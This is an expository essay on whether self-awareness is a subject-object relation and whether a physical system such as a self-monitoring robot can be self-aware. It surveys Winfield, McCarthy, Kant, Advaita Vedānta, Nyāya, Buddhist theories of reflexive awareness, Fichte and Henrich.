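# Self-awareness and the subject-object relation: can a physical system that monitors itself be aware of itself?

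## What the dispute is about

Self-awareness is a subject's awareness of itself or of its own experience. Philosophers have argued about it since antiquity, and, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists took it up in the 1980s and 1990s. Most awareness involves a subject and an object, such as a person who sees and the tree she sees. The dispute is over whether self-awareness also has this structure. One tradition denies that the most basic kind of self-awareness does, and some in that tradition conclude from this that the self is not part of the physical world. Another tradition treats self-awareness as a function, such as monitoring or modelling a system's own states, and holds that any suitable physical system could perform it.

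### A robot and a stomach-ache

A robot can measure the charge in its own battery and, when the charge falls below a set level, suspend its current task and drive to a charging station. The roboticist Alan Winfield used this example in Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012) to define a minimal self-awareness, in which a system monitors some internal property and reacts with an appropriate behaviour when that property changes. By this definition, a robot that only recorded its charge would not be minimally self-aware, but one that also switched on a warning light when the charge was low would be.

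The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* points out that a person with a stomach-ache does not first detect an unpleasant experience and then wonder whose it might be. Ludwig Wittgenstein had a sharper version of this point, which the same encyclopedia's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) retells. Someone caught in a tangle of bodies may see a broken arm and wrongly take it for his own, but if he feels a pain in the arm, it makes no sense for him to wonder whether the pain is his.

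Neither the person nor the robot has to find out whose state it is, so this can't be the difference between them, if there is one. The robot's gauge connects only to its own battery, and no step in the program works out whose battery is low. The philosopher John Perry calls a source of information "necessarily self-informative" if it can only ever inform a subject about that same subject. The gauge nearly meets this definition, and fails only because an engineer could wire it to another robot's battery.

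So any difference must lie elsewhere. Perhaps the ache feels like something and the low charge does not. Perhaps the person can think of the ache as her own, while the robot has only a number in a register and no thought about itself as itself. Or the two kinds of awareness may differ in structure. The gauge and the battery are two things, one of which registers the other, whereas the ache and the awareness of it seem to be one thing. Or the person may just have much more of what the robot has.

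A machine can be designed to return to its charger without monitoring its own state. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small robots, his "tortoises", that drove towards moderate light and turned away from strong light. No component measured the battery. Walter claimed that as the battery ran down, the circuit would amplify less, so the tortoise would no longer turn away from strong light and would drive on to the lamp in its hutch, where the charger was. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a guide to the circuits, finds no record of this working, and neither a restored tortoise nor later replicas have done it. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, examined a newsreel in which the tortoise Elsie drives straight home and concluded that somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot. In Walter's design, a low battery was supposed to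 change what the tortoise did without any part of it registering that the battery was low. A self-monitoring routine, by contrast, detects a state of the system and makes the result available for control or report.

### The terms

The subject is whoever or whatever is aware. An object is anything that appears in awareness as distinct from that awareness, and it need not be physical. A tree is an object for somebody looking at it, a prime number for somebody thinking about it, and yesterday's headache for somebody remembering it. The phenomenologist Dan Zahavi, who studies experience as people live through it in the tradition of Edmund Husserl, argues that awareness of an object always involves a divide between what appears and the one to whom it appears. If so, awareness of an object is a poor model for basic self-awareness. Awareness without this divide, if it exists, is called non-objectifying.

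Attention selects part of what we are aware of for closer notice, so we can be aware of things without attending to them. Jean-Paul Sartre gives the example of a man counting the cigarettes in a case. The man attends to the cigarettes and gives no thought to himself, yet if somebody asks what he is doing, he answers at once that he is counting. Sartre took this to show that the man had been aware of his counting all along. A sceptic can reply that he noticed it only when he was asked.

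Psychologists often draw the boundary elsewhere. In a survey of the psychological literature, Morin defines self-awareness as "the capacity of becoming the object of one's own attention". By that definition, Sartre's man is not self-aware until he turns his attention to himself. The definition works well enough for research with questionnaires and self-recognition tests, but it makes the subject-object relation part of what "self-awareness" means, so researchers can't use it to find out whether basic self-awareness involves that relation.

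"Conscious" has a transitive use, in which a person is conscious *of* something, such as a smell of smoke, and an intransitive use, in which a person or a mental state is conscious rather than unconscious. David Armstrong, William Lycan and David Rosenthal developed monitoring theories, which explain the intransitive use in terms of the transitive one. On these theories, an ache is conscious because the person who has it is conscious of it, through a further mental state directed at the ache. Phenomenologists reject this explanation, partly because they think it leads to a regress in which each state needs another to make it conscious.

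A representation is a state that stands for something and can be inaccurate. The robot's reading of 80 per cent represents the charge in its battery, and misrepresents it if the sensor is faulty. Because the battery's charge is not a mental state, the reading is a first-order representation, even though it concerns a part of the robot itself. A higher-order representation is a mental state that represents another mental state of the same subject, as when somebody believes that she is angry. To have anything like this, a machine would have to represent its own information as well as its own hardware. The computer scientist John McCarthy wanted roughly that. His *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995) takes consciousness of self in AI to consist in a program's having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. In one of his examples, a robot concludes that its memory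 does not settle a question and that it must look for the answer outside.

A self-model is a lasting representation of the whole system that the system uses to guide itself. Winfield ranks it above the battery check, which only lets a robot react. A robot with a continuously updated self-model can run the model inside a simulation of its surroundings, test several actions and choose the one that looks safest.

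### Awareness of an experience, awareness of a self

A person with a stomach-ache may be aware of the ache and also of herself as the one who has it. Armstrong accepted the first kind of awareness but denied the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness of Self*, he held that inner perception reveals a mental state without assigning it to anyone, and that the perceiver adds the idea of a mind to which the state belongs, which is a small piece of theory. David Hume had said something similar in the eighteenth century. Whenever he examined what he called himself, he found some particular perception, such as heat, cold, love or hatred, but never a self apart from these perceptions.

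Martine Nida-Rümelin, a contemporary philosopher, takes the opposite view. She argues that whenever an experience presents something to a subject, the subject is also aware of itself as the one to whom the thing appears, without being an object to itself. The stomach-ache example seems to support her view. If inner perception revealed only an ownerless ache, it would be puzzling that nobody can reasonably wonder whose ache it is. Armstrong's side can reply that inner perception reaches only one's own states, so the question never has more than one answer. The robot's gauge works the same way, and nobody supposes that the gauge is aware of a self.

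Self-awareness requires being aware of oneself *as* oneself. A woman who looks at an old photograph of herself as a child and doesn't recognise herself is aware of a person who happens to be her, but she isn't aware of that person as herself.

### What a system can do and what it is like

Functional self-awareness is a system's ability to detect, use and report information about itself. Phenomenal self-awareness concerns what it is like for the subject to have its experiences. By Winfield's definition, the battery robot has a little functional self-awareness. He deliberately chose an undemanding definition because, he wrote, self-awareness in humans is arguably synonymous with sentience, and engineers have no idea how to build a sentient system.

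McCarthy remarked that if the advocates of qualia (the felt qualities of experience) are right, robots will apparently not need qualia to behave in any way humans do. That would make an engineer's work easier, but it would also mean that no behaviour on its own can establish that felt experience is present.

Not everybody accepts that the functional and the phenomenal can be separated so cleanly. Peter Carruthers, a defender of higher-order theory, argues that there is something it is like to be an organism only if the organism can be aware of its own mental states. If he is right, feeling requires a functional capacity. Phenomenologists hold that feeling already includes an awareness of itself and that the capacity to reflect comes later, if at all. This is why they attribute self-awareness to many animals and Carruthers attributes it to far fewer.

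### "Transcendent" and "transcendental"

The older literature often uses the words "transcendental" and "transcendent", and readers have confused them from the start. In an appendix to his *Prolegomena* (1783), *On What Can Be Done To Make Metaphysics*, Immanuel Kant complained that a reviewer had not once grasped what he meant by "transcendental". He explained that the word signifies something that precedes experience and serves only to make knowledge through experience possible, not something that passes beyond all experience. When concepts overstep experience, Kant called their use transcendent. UC Davis' *Kant Lexicon* likewise distinguishes the transcendental, which concerns the possibility of a priori cognition (knowledge that does not rest on experience), from the transcendent, which concerns what allegedly lies beyond the limits of experience.

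Kant held that "the 'I think' must be able to accompany all my representations", since otherwise a person's experiences would not be united as hers. This is a transcendental claim, about a condition that experience must meet. He also denied that any inner intuition presents the self as an object, but he did not infer that the self is a thing in some other realm. For him, the "I" is purely formal, and its only function is to unify experience. Writers who call the self transcendent make a much stronger claim, that it lies outside the world of objects altogether, including the physical world.

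### Two questions

The dispute involves two questions that people often answer together. The relation question is whether basic self-awareness is a relation between a subject and an object. The physical question is whether a purely physical system can have basic self-awareness.

The relation question is separate from the question of how many mental states are involved. Franz Brentano, Husserl's teacher, thought that a single act of hearing has the sound as its primary object and itself as its secondary object, so on his view there is a subject-object relation but only one state. The physical question covers living bodies as well as robots, so someone who thinks that living bodies can be aware of themselves but circuits cannot would still answer yes.

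Gärtner (2023), in *The Functional and Embodied Nature of Pre-reflective Self-consciousness*, sorts current theories by whether they treat self-awareness as a relation, then asks how well each fits into the natural world. He finds that the relational theories fit well but leave out the subjective side of experience, while the non-relational theories include the subjective side but cannot explain how it could be part of nature. He therefore proposes a hybrid in which self-awareness is partly a functional role and partly a matter of having a body. His survey could give the impression that answering one of these questions also answers the other.

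A person can be aware of a physical thing without being aware of it as an object. Someone who reaches for a tool may have to look for the tool, but she does not have to look for her hand. She is aware of her hand in using it, and phenomenologists deny that this is awareness of an object, though the hand is physical. A person can also think about an immaterial soul, which is then an object of her thought whether or not souls exist. Being an object therefore depends on how someone is aware of a thing, not on whether the thing is physical. Whether the self is physical and whether self-awareness presents it as an object are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers have defenders, or at least philosophers who come close.

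| | A physical system can have basic self-awareness | No purely physical system can have it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a subject-object relation | Armstrong, Lycan, Rosenthal: a further state of the same system is directed at the experience | Descartes and Berkeley, on one reading: an immaterial mind perceives itself |
| It is not a subject-object relation | Wittgenstein and Anscombe: "I" as used in "I have a pain" picks out no object, and there is no soul either | Advaita Vedānta: the witnessing self is never an object and does not belong to the physical world |

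Some of these placements need qualification. Scholars disagree over whether René Descartes thought that he perceived himself or inferred his own existence, but they agree that he concluded his true self was an immaterial mind. Wittgenstein and G. E. M. Anscombe were writing about the word "I" rather than about experience. Wittgenstein thought that people notice that "I have a pain" does not rest on identifying a body, and then suppose that it must rest on identifying something bodiless, when it rests on no identification at all. Anscombe argued that "I" does not refer to anything. If it did, she thought, it could refer only to an immaterial soul, and there are independent reasons to think that no such souls exist. Neither of them explained how a physical system comes to be aware of itself, so they belong in that cell mainly because they refused to infer an immaterial self.

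Advaita Vedānta is a school of Hindu philosophy whose doctrine of a witnessing self fits the remaining cell better than any European theory does. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, various Advaita thinkers denied that self-awareness exists without a body, so the placement applies to the witness and not to everything the school taught about the "I". The Persian philosopher Avicenna comes near the same cell. In the eleventh century he imagined a newly created person floating in a void with all senses disabled, and held that this person would still be aware of himself. He concluded that the self of which the person is aware cannot be a bodily thing known through the senses.

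Many of the best-known figures answer only the relation question. Kant and Husserl both deny that basic self-awareness presents the self as an object, and both treat this awareness as a condition of experience. That leaves open what sort of thing, if any, meets the condition. To conclude that it is not physical, one needs a further premise, such as that anything physical could be an object to itself.

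## The view that the knower can never be an object

In the *Bṛhadāraṇyaka Upaniṣad*, one of the oldest philosophical texts in Sanskrit, the sage Yājñavalkya asks his wife Maitreyī how one could know the knower. Advaita Vedānta built a theory of consciousness around his question. Śaṅkara, the eighth-century philosopher who is still the school's highest authority, answered that no means of knowing could reveal the knower and that none is needed, because the knower is evident without ever becoming an object.

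### The witness

Advaitins call this knower the witness (*sākṣin*). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śaṅkara*, the witness is only the witnessing itself, not a separate entity, and it performs no action. When a woman looks at a jar, her mind takes on the form of the jar, and this mental state is manifest to her in the presence of the witness. Her pains, daydreams and thoughts about her own thinking are manifest to her in the same way. So the witness is not an inner sense or a higher-order monitor. When she notices that she is angry, her mind does the noticing, and the witness illuminates it along with everything else.

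Śaṅkara thought that the mind is made of a subtle, transparent kind of matter, which can reflect consciousness as a mirror reflects light, whereas a rock is too opaque to do so. He held that the sense of being an "I" also belongs to this material mind. He could therefore accept that matter monitors itself and forms a notion of itself, but he denied that matter could be conscious on its own, because he thought that nothing inert can give rise to sentience.

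### The seer and the seen

A later Advaita primer, the *Dṛg-dṛśya-viveka* ("Discrimination of the seer and the seen"), opens with an argument for the witness. The eye sees colours and shapes. The mind perceives the eye, for instance when it notices that the eye is sharp or dull. The witness perceives the mind and its changing states, and nothing perceives the witness. At each step, what sees is distinct from what it sees. If something perceived the witness, it would be the real seer, and the supposed witness would be one more thing seen.

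Śaṅkara supported the premise by arguing that a cognition can no more make an object of itself than a knife can cut itself. But a barber can shave himself, and it isn't obvious that knowing is more like cutting than like shaving. Śaṅkara could reply that the barber's hand shaves his chin, so one part of him acts on another, while consciousness has no parts. But a brain has many parts, and this reply will persuade only someone who already accepts that the knower has none.

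Śaṅkara's pupil Padmapāda argued that consciousness is not an object of consciousness because the two would not differ in nature, any more than light differs from light (translated in Schmücker 2019, *On Pre-reflectivity of Self-consciousness in the Traditions of Advaita and Viśiṣṭādvaita Vedānta*). Prakāśātman, who commented on the passage in the twelfth century, added that whatever differs from consciousness must be non-consciousness. An object has to differ from the consciousness of it, so a consciousness that became an object would no longer be consciousness.

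Rāmānuja and his followers in the rival Viśiṣṭādvaita school of Vedānta rejected this last step. They held that an awareness can become an object and still be an awareness. People remember having known things, and what they remember is still a case of knowing. This seems right, because "object" describes a thing's role in someone's awareness, not what the thing is made of. An Advaitin can answer that memory reaches only a past state of the mind and never the witness that is aware now. But that defends a narrower claim, that the subject cannot be its own object in the present moment. Strawson, in *Radical self-awareness*, distinguishes this claim from the general one and disputes both. Gilbert Ryle accepted that the self systematically eludes its own notice but found nothing mysterious in it.

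### How a cognition comes to light

Followers of Nyāya, a realist school known for its logic, explained differently how people know their own minds. On their account, a man who looks at a jar first has a cognition whose object is the jar. A moment later he may have a second cognition, whose object is the first, and which he would express as "I know the jar". The first cognition reveals the jar whether or not the second one follows. Modern higher-order theories are otherwise similar, but they hold that the first state would not be conscious without the second.

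Śaṅkara objected that if a cognition needs a second cognition to reveal it, the second needs a third, and so on without end, so no perception could ever be revealed. J. G. Fichte used a similar regress in Germany a thousand years later. The argument assumes that a cognition can reveal something only if it has itself been revealed, which Nyāya denies. If an unnoticed cognition can reveal a jar, an unnoticed second cognition can reveal the first. The series can therefore stop at any point, with its last cognition unnoticed.

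Śrīharṣa, a twelfth-century philosopher and poet whom many scholars count as an Advaitin, tried to supply the missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śrīharṣa* reconstructs his reasoning and points out its weaknesses. He observed that nobody having a conscious experience doubts whether she is having it. If her awareness of the experience were a separate state, it could be missing, and then she could doubt. A Nyāya philosopher can reply that a separate awareness accompanies every conscious experience. Śrīharṣa answered that the series of awarenesses would then either never end or end with one of which the person is unaware. She could doubt whether she had that last awareness, and therefore doubt each earlier one, back to the original experience. His opponent can still avoid this conclusion by admitting that people are sometimes unaware of their own experiences.

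To block this escape, Śrīharṣa argued from action. A rational person who sees a chair and sits on it must be sure that the chair exists. She needs evidence to be sure, and her evidence is her seeing. If she were unaware of her seeing, she could not appeal to it, so she would have no right to be sure and would not sit down. If her awareness of her seeing were a further state, she would have to be aware of that state too, and the regress would return.

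This is the best of the arguments against Nyāya, but it seems to confuse having evidence with citing it. Someone who sits down relies on seeing the chair, but she has to be aware of her seeing only if somebody asks how she knew the chair was there, and a later cognition can supply that answer. Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only to rational agents.

Citsukha, an early thirteenth-century Advaitin who wrote a commentary on Śrīharṣa, argued instead that the later cognition comes too late. According to Dasgupta's *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2* (1932), Citsukha described perceiving a jug as a mental activity that stops before a new activity begins and produces the thought "I know the jug". By then the first awareness has gone, so the thought cannot be directly aware of it. A Nyāya philosopher could reply that the first cognition only has to last until the next one arises,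 but neither side could measure how long a cognition lasts.

The two schools also meant different things by "cognition". *Sambodhi 1996 Vol 20* explains that Advaita treats what Nyāya calls cognition as a passing modification of the mind, distinct from consciousness itself. Śaṅkara agreed with Nyāya that no passing mental state reveals itself. He used the knife analogy against Buddhist philosophers such as Dharmakīrti, who held that a cognition reveals itself together with its object. But he thought the constant witness reveals mental states, whereas Nyāya thought another mental state does.

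His position therefore needs both arguments. The regress argument is meant to show that something must be evident without help from anything else, and the argument from seer and seen is meant to show that nothing can be evident to itself as an object. If both work, something is evident to itself without being an object. A Buddhist can accept the regress argument and reject the rule about seer and seen. Śrīharṣa rejected the rule too. He argued that the relation between an awareness and its object cannot be a third thing distinct from both, because another relation would then be needed to attach it to each of them. He concluded that an awareness and its object need not be distinct, so an awareness may well be aware of itself.

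### Citsukha's definition

Ānandabodha, another Advaitin, argued that whatever a cognition reveals is an object of cognition, just as every śiṃśapā is a tree. Since the self is not an object of cognition, no cognition reveals it. Shah and Kansara (1996), in *Sambodhi 1996 Vol 20*, print the formal argument he built on this. In it, he concludes that the knower does not depend on a cognition to be manifest, because he is immediately evident without being an object of cognition, as awareness itself is. The argument relies heavily on this comparison with awareness, which a follower of Nyāya would reject, since he thinks that awareness becomes evident only when another cognition takes it as an object.

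According to Dasgupta, Citsukha was probably the first to define self-luminosity formally. He held that something is self-luminous if it is not an object of any cognition but is still fit for people to treat as immediately evident.

The condition that it is *not an object of any cognition* excludes things like jugs. A jug seen in good light is immediately evident to the person who sees it, because she does not infer it or learn of it from someone else. If being immediately evident were enough, jugs would be self-luminous.

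The condition that it is *immediately evident* excludes things nobody has come across. A pebble that no one has ever seen or thought of, for example, is not an object of anyone's cognition, but it isn't evident to anyone either.

The word *fit* has to exclude desires and feelings. A desire exists only in the mind that has it, so nobody cognises it in the way she cognises a jug, and yet it seems immediately evident. An objector could therefore claim that desires are self-luminous. Advaitins answer that a desire is a form of the mind which people mistakenly superimpose on consciousness. Its immediacy comes from consciousness, so the desire itself is not fit to be called immediate. The objector then points out that, according to Advaita, jugs are superimposed on consciousness as well. If superimposition makes a thing unfit, jugs are already excluded, and the condition about not being an object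 is unnecessary. Citsukha replied that a jug turns out not to be immediate only when a person finally realises brahman, the single reality that Advaitins take to underlie everything. Until then, perceived things count as immediate, and the condition is needed to exclude them. He therefore judges desires by the ultimate standard and jugs by the everyday one, and it is hard to see what justifies the difference.

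The word "fit" also accounts for dreamless sleep, when a person does not treat anything as evident. A thing can remain fit to be treated as evident even when nobody is treating it that way, so consciousness can remain self-luminous during such sleep. If self-luminosity consisted in people's actually treating a thing as evident, consciousness would lose it every night.

Citsukha also argued that nobody can say what makes something an object of knowledge. If an object is whatever knowing changes, then a person who now knows about something long past would have to change a thing that no longer exists. If it is whatever a person acts on as a result of knowing, then when someone picks up a piece of silver, the dross in it is also an object, though she may not know it is there. If it is whatever gives rise to the knowledge, then the eye and the light are objects too. And it cannot be whatever consciousness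 contains, because consciousness is internal and the jug is out on the table. Citsukha used these puzzles to argue that the world of objects is a false appearance. They are also a problem for his own definition, which relies on the notion of an object, though he could say that he borrowed the notion from his opponents.

### Dreamless sleep

If consciousness were always a relation between a subject and an object, it would stop when there were no objects. Śaṅkara held that consciousness continues in dreamless sleep, even though objects disappear, along with the sense of being somebody who knows or acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares his view to keeping one's eyes open in a pitch-black room, where one still sees but there is nothing to see. He added that nobody could show that consciousness stops, because people have never observed their own unconsciousness and so have no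 observed cases from which to infer it.

Advaitins found positive evidence in what people say on waking, such as "I slept well and knew nothing". Citsukha took such a remark to report an experience, holding that the sleeper was aware of her ignorance and later remembers it. Critics can reply that she infers her ignorance from having no memories of the past few hours and seeing that it is now morning. Advaitins also have to explain what stored the memory, since remembering is a function of the mind and the ordinary mind is dormant in dreamless sleep.

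Śaṅkara's point about observation supports neither side, because nobody can observe herself being unconscious, whether or not consciousness ever stops. The appeal to sleep makes awareness without an object easier to imagine, but gives little reason to believe that such awareness occurs every night.

### What Śaṅkara took from scripture

Advaita makes the strongest claim of the views considered here. It holds that consciousness does not change, takes no part in causation, is one in all beings and is identical with brahman. Consciousness is transcendent in that it is neither identical with nor contained in any physical or mental object, though Śaṅkara did not place it in a separate realm. Objects depend on consciousness as pots depend on clay, and from the ultimate standpoint only consciousness exists.

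He did not think that reasoning could prove nonduality. He accepted it on the authority of the Upaniṣads and used argument to explain and defend it. Even if the arguments about seer and seen are sound, they show at most that there is a consciousness that is never an object. They don't show how many such consciousnesses there are or what they are made of.

Śaṅkara offers a further argument that might seem to go beyond this point. In a passage that Schmücker translates, he says that the self is established before anyone uses a means of knowledge, because the use of such means depends on it. He adds that a person can refute something adventitious, but not the essential nature of the one doing the refuting. Kant also thought that all knowledge presupposes the subject, but he drew a much weaker conclusion.

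### Kant and the empty "I"

Kant's requirement that the "I think" be able to accompany all of a person's representations leaves open what the "I" is. The Paralogisms chapter of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787) discusses philosophers who hoped to prove, by reflecting on the "I think" alone, that the soul is a substance, that it is simple and that it remains the same over time. At A346/B404 (the page numbers of the first and second editions), Kant calls the "I" a simple representation with no content of its own, a consciousness that accompanies all concepts but is not itself a concept. Through it we represent only a subject of thoughts, which he labels *x*. We know *x* only through the thoughts that are its predicates, and apart from them we have no concept of it. Any attempt to judge it is circular, because we must use the "I" to make the judgement.

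The first paralogism that Kant examined, meaning an argument that fails because of its form, runs roughly as follows. Whatever can be thought of only as a subject, and never as a property of something else, is a substance. In all my thinking I am the subject, and never a property of something else. Therefore I am a substance. Kant replied that the argument uses "subject" in two senses. In the first premise, a subject is a thing we could encounter in experience. In the second, it is only the position that "I" occupies in every thought, and we cannot learn from that position what the thinker is.

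Kant argued that the sense of remaining the same person proves just as little. He compared thinking substances to elastic balls that pass on their motion when they collide. If each substance could likewise pass on all its states, together with the consciousness of them, to the next, the last in the row would be conscious of all the earlier states as its own, although no single substance had lasted throughout.

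Kant thought that materialism could not explain the thinking self. But in the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he allowed that whatever underlies the bodies we perceive might, in itself, also be what thinks. His claim about the subject is purely transcendental, and nobody can infer the subject's nature from it.

A Kantian would object to Śaṅkara's step from "every act of knowing presupposes consciousness" to "there is a consciousness that never changes". An Advaitin would reply that Kant overlooked self-luminosity because he assumed that we can know what something is only if experience presents it as an object. Kant's view is closer to the Advaitin's than this reply suggests. In the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he wrote that in the "I think" a person is conscious *that* she is, but not of what she is in herself. Kant thought that this left almost everything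 about the self to be learned, and that nobody could learn it by introspection, whereas an Advaitin thinks that nothing is left to learn, since the self just is this consciousness.

### Schopenhauer and Wittgenstein

Arthur Schopenhauer, who regarded himself as Kant's heir, defined the subject in *The World as Will and Representation* (1818) as that which knows everything and is known by none. He wrote that each of us is this subject only in so far as we know things, not in so far as we are known. Even a person's own body is an object for her. In his view, space and time are forms in which objects appear. They do not apply to the subject, so it makes no sense to ask where the subject is or how many subjects there are.

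This closely resembles Advaita, and not entirely by coincidence, since Schopenhauer read the Upaniṣads in a Latin translation and quoted them in support of the claim that the knower cannot be known. But although he claimed to know what lies behind appearances, he identified it with will, a blind striving that each person encounters in herself as wanting and acting, rather than with the knowing subject. He held that subject and object exist only in relation to each other. His knowing subject is transcendental in the sense that it is a condition of there being a world of objects. He later described the intellect as a function of the brain.

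Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had read Schopenhauer, took up the theme in remarks 5.63 to 5.641 of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). He imagines writing a book called *The World as I Found It*. The book would describe his body and record which parts of it obey his will, but it could not mention the subject, and in this sense, he says, there is no subject. He then compares the subject to an eye, which does not appear in its own visual field and cannot be inferred from anything there. He concludes that the subject is a limit of the world and not a part of it.

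Wittgenstein treats the subject as a limit of the world, which is no more a further thing beyond the world than the edge of a visual field is an object just out of view. When the self shrinks to a point without extension, as he puts it, the world remains. He still speaks of a "metaphysical subject", and scholars disagree about how seriously he meant the phrase. But he distinguishes this subject from the human body and from the soul that psychology studies, and he gives it no properties from which anyone could infer what it is made of. He is therefore closer to Kant than to Śaṅkara, although he gives the subject no function, not even the unifying of experience that Kant assigns to it.

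### Natorp on describing the subject

Paul Natorp, a follower of Kant who taught at Marburg, asked what this view meant for psychology. In an 1888 book, he observed that when he tried to attend to his hearing, he attended to the sound. He held that "The sound sounds to me" and "I hear the sound" describe the same fact, and he envied anyone who could also perceive the hearing. He argued that conscious states differ only in what the person is conscious of, and that the consciousness itself is the same whether its object is a single sensation or a whole world. Padmapāda had argued similarly that perceptions of blue and yellow differ only in the color perceived.

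Edmund Husserl disagreed with Natorp's view that consciousness has no features of its own. Someone can see, imagine or remember the same glass, and these are different ways of being conscious of one thing. Natorp's defenders can count the difference as part of what appears, but then "what appears" covers everything anyone could describe, and consciousness lacks features only because they have assigned every feature to something else.

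Natorp went further and argued that to describe subjective life is already to turn it into an object. A description needs concepts, which fix what was moving and generalize what was particular. It also puts the experience in front of the person describing it, when she wanted to capture living through it. He concluded that psychology could not observe the subjective directly and would have to reconstruct it by working back from objective results, such as the claims of the sciences and of everyday life, to the experience from which people had built them. Natorp's "I" is the centre for which there are contents. It is transcendental in Kant's sense, and he made no claim that it belongs to another realm.

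Anyone who says that the subject can never be an object faces a problem, since saying so is already talking about the subject. In the broad sense in which a prime number is an object for somebody thinking about it, the subject is an object for anybody who reads Kant. Kant could accept this, because the thought of an *x* that has these thoughts picks out the subject by its role without presenting it. So the claim has to be that no one can be presented with the subject, while it is aware, in the way that she is presented with a tree when she looks at it. Natorp's conclusion about psychology needs the further premise that describing an experience always distorts it, and he gave little reason to think that a description must change what it describes.

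## Self-awareness as a feature of experience itself

Advaitins held that a person's mental states are evident to her because an unchanging witness illuminates them. Dignāga, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of the late fifth and early sixth centuries, thought that mental states need no witness because every cognition is aware of itself as well as of its object. As a Buddhist, he did not believe in a lasting self, and he held that this reflexive awareness (*svasaṃvedana*) begins and ends with each mental state. European philosophers, starting with J. G. Fichte in the 1790s, came to a similar idea by asking how anyone can be aware of herself as "I".

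### Dignāga on memory

A woman who saw a blue jar yesterday can remember the jar today, and she can also remember seeing it. Dignāga thought that people can remember only what they have experienced, so she must have experienced her seeing as well as the jar. If she experienced her seeing through a second cognition, she can remember that cognition too, so she must have experienced that one through a third, and so on without end. Dignāga concluded that the seeing was aware of itself.

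*On the Argument of Infinite Regress in Proving Self-awareness* (2018) points out that the *Pramāṇasamuccaya*, where Dignāga argues this, also contains a simpler regress argument. It does not appeal to memory, and it resembles the one Śaṅkara later used against Nyāya. Dignāga added that a mind caught in such a regress would never move on to a new object, though minds plainly do.

Dignāga also argued that a cognition has two appearances, that of its object and its own. If seeing a jar had only the appearance of the jar, someone who became aware of her seeing would find only the jar again, and she could not tell her awareness of the seeing from the seeing itself. He applied the theory to desire, anger, pleasure and pain, and even to conceptual thought. Someone who thinks of an animal as a cow applies a concept to it, but he held that her awareness of thinking this involves no concept and counts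 as a kind of perception.

The argument from memory proves less than Dignāga wanted. Mascarello (2025), in *Self‑Awareness in Tibetan Buddhism*, reports Birgit Kellner's objection that the argument establishes self-awareness only for cognitions that people can remember. Dignāga attributed self-awareness to cognitions whether or not anyone recalls them later, but he never clearly claimed that people can remember all their cognitions. The regress argument has a similar weakness, because the regress continues only if the woman can remember the second cognition as well as the first. A follower of Nyāya can say that she remembers seeing the jar but doesn't remember noticing that she saw it.

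Scholars also disagree about whether Dignāga's reflexive awareness is free of the subject-object relation. Many read him as saying that the subjective side of a cognition is aware of its objective side, which would mean the relation still holds within a single cognition. Kellner reads him as describing our access to how things such as jars or feelings appear to us, for instance as desirable or undesirable. According to Mascarello, Dignāga did not explain how this access works.

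### The sword and the rat

The most determined critics of reflexive awareness were also Buddhists, from the Madhyamaka school, which holds that nothing has a nature of its own. In the eighth century Śāntideva wrote that a mind cannot see itself, just as the blade of a sword cannot cut itself. The image is no more convincing here than when Śaṅkara used it to defend his witness. Śāntideva's opponents compared a cognition to a lamp, which lights itself as well as the room. He replied that a lamp doesn't light itself, because darkness never hid it.

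Śāntideva still had to explain how people remember their experiences. He compared this to a rat's poisonous bite. Commentators explain that a man feels the bite but doesn't know it is poisonous, and when he falls ill months later he realises that the rat poisoned him. In the same way, the woman remembers the jar and realises that she must have seen it, although she was not aware of seeing it at the time.

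Some memories do involve this kind of inference. A woman who knows how a film ends may conclude that she must have seen it. But remembering the evening at the cinema is different, and the rat-bite example doesn't explain the difference. Śāntideva's defenders could say that her memory of the evening preserves more of how things looked, such as the screen from a seat near the back. She would then remember a view of the screen and could easily infer that the view was hers. Dignāga's argument fails if remembering an experience involves nothing more than this, and it isn't clear what else it involves.

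Śāntarakṣita, another eighth-century Buddhist, defended reflexive awareness without claiming that a cognition acts on itself. He argued that a cognition has no parts, so it has no separate knower, thing known and act of knowing. Its self-awareness is simply its being sentient rather than inert. The comparison with a sword, which cannot cut itself, is then irrelevant, because nothing in a cognition acts on anything else. But a critic who thinks that a cognition can reveal a jar without being aware of itself will say that Śāntarakṣita has only relabelled sentience as self-awareness.

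### The regress

Dieter Henrich, who taught at Heidelberg, revived Fichte's thinking about self-awareness in his 1966 essay *Fichtes ursprüngliche Einsicht* ("Fichte's original insight", translated 2021). He argued that Descartes, Leibniz and Kant had used the "I" as a foundation for other knowledge without examining it closely. All three, he said, assumed that a thinker becomes aware of herself by turning her attention from other objects to herself. Henrich called this the reflection theory and credited Fichte as the first to see that it cannot work.

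Fichte complained that if we become conscious of our consciousness only by making it an object, we become conscious of *that* consciousness only by making it an object in turn. Philosophers who proceed in this way always presuppose a subject and never find it. He thought that every earlier system rested on this mistake, including Kant's. His argument has four steps:

1. A mental act is self-aware only if a further act takes it as an object.
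2. The further act can make the first one self-aware only if it is self-aware itself.
3. So the further act needs another act directed at it, which needs another, without end.
4. Nobody performs an endless series of acts, so no act is ever self-aware.

Since people are obviously aware of their experiences, Fichte rejected the assumption that self-awareness always comes from a further act. A defender of monitoring can keep this assumption and deny step 2 by holding that an unconscious monitor is enough to make an experience conscious. Fichte thought that an unconscious act at the end of the series would leave all the others unconscious. Zahavi (2007), in *The Heidelberg School and the Limits of Reflection*, asks why one unconscious state should become conscious just because another unconscious state is directed at it. Monitoring theorists need to explain this, but denying step 2 still stops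 the regress.

### The circle

Henrich's own argument is a dilemma about what turns back on itself in reflection, and it does not depend on an endless series. If what turns back is already aware of itself as "I", the reflection theory presupposes what it was meant to explain. If it is not, Henrich argued, reflection can never produce self-awareness, because in self-awareness the knower and the known are identical, and something that is not an "I" cannot be identical with an "I".

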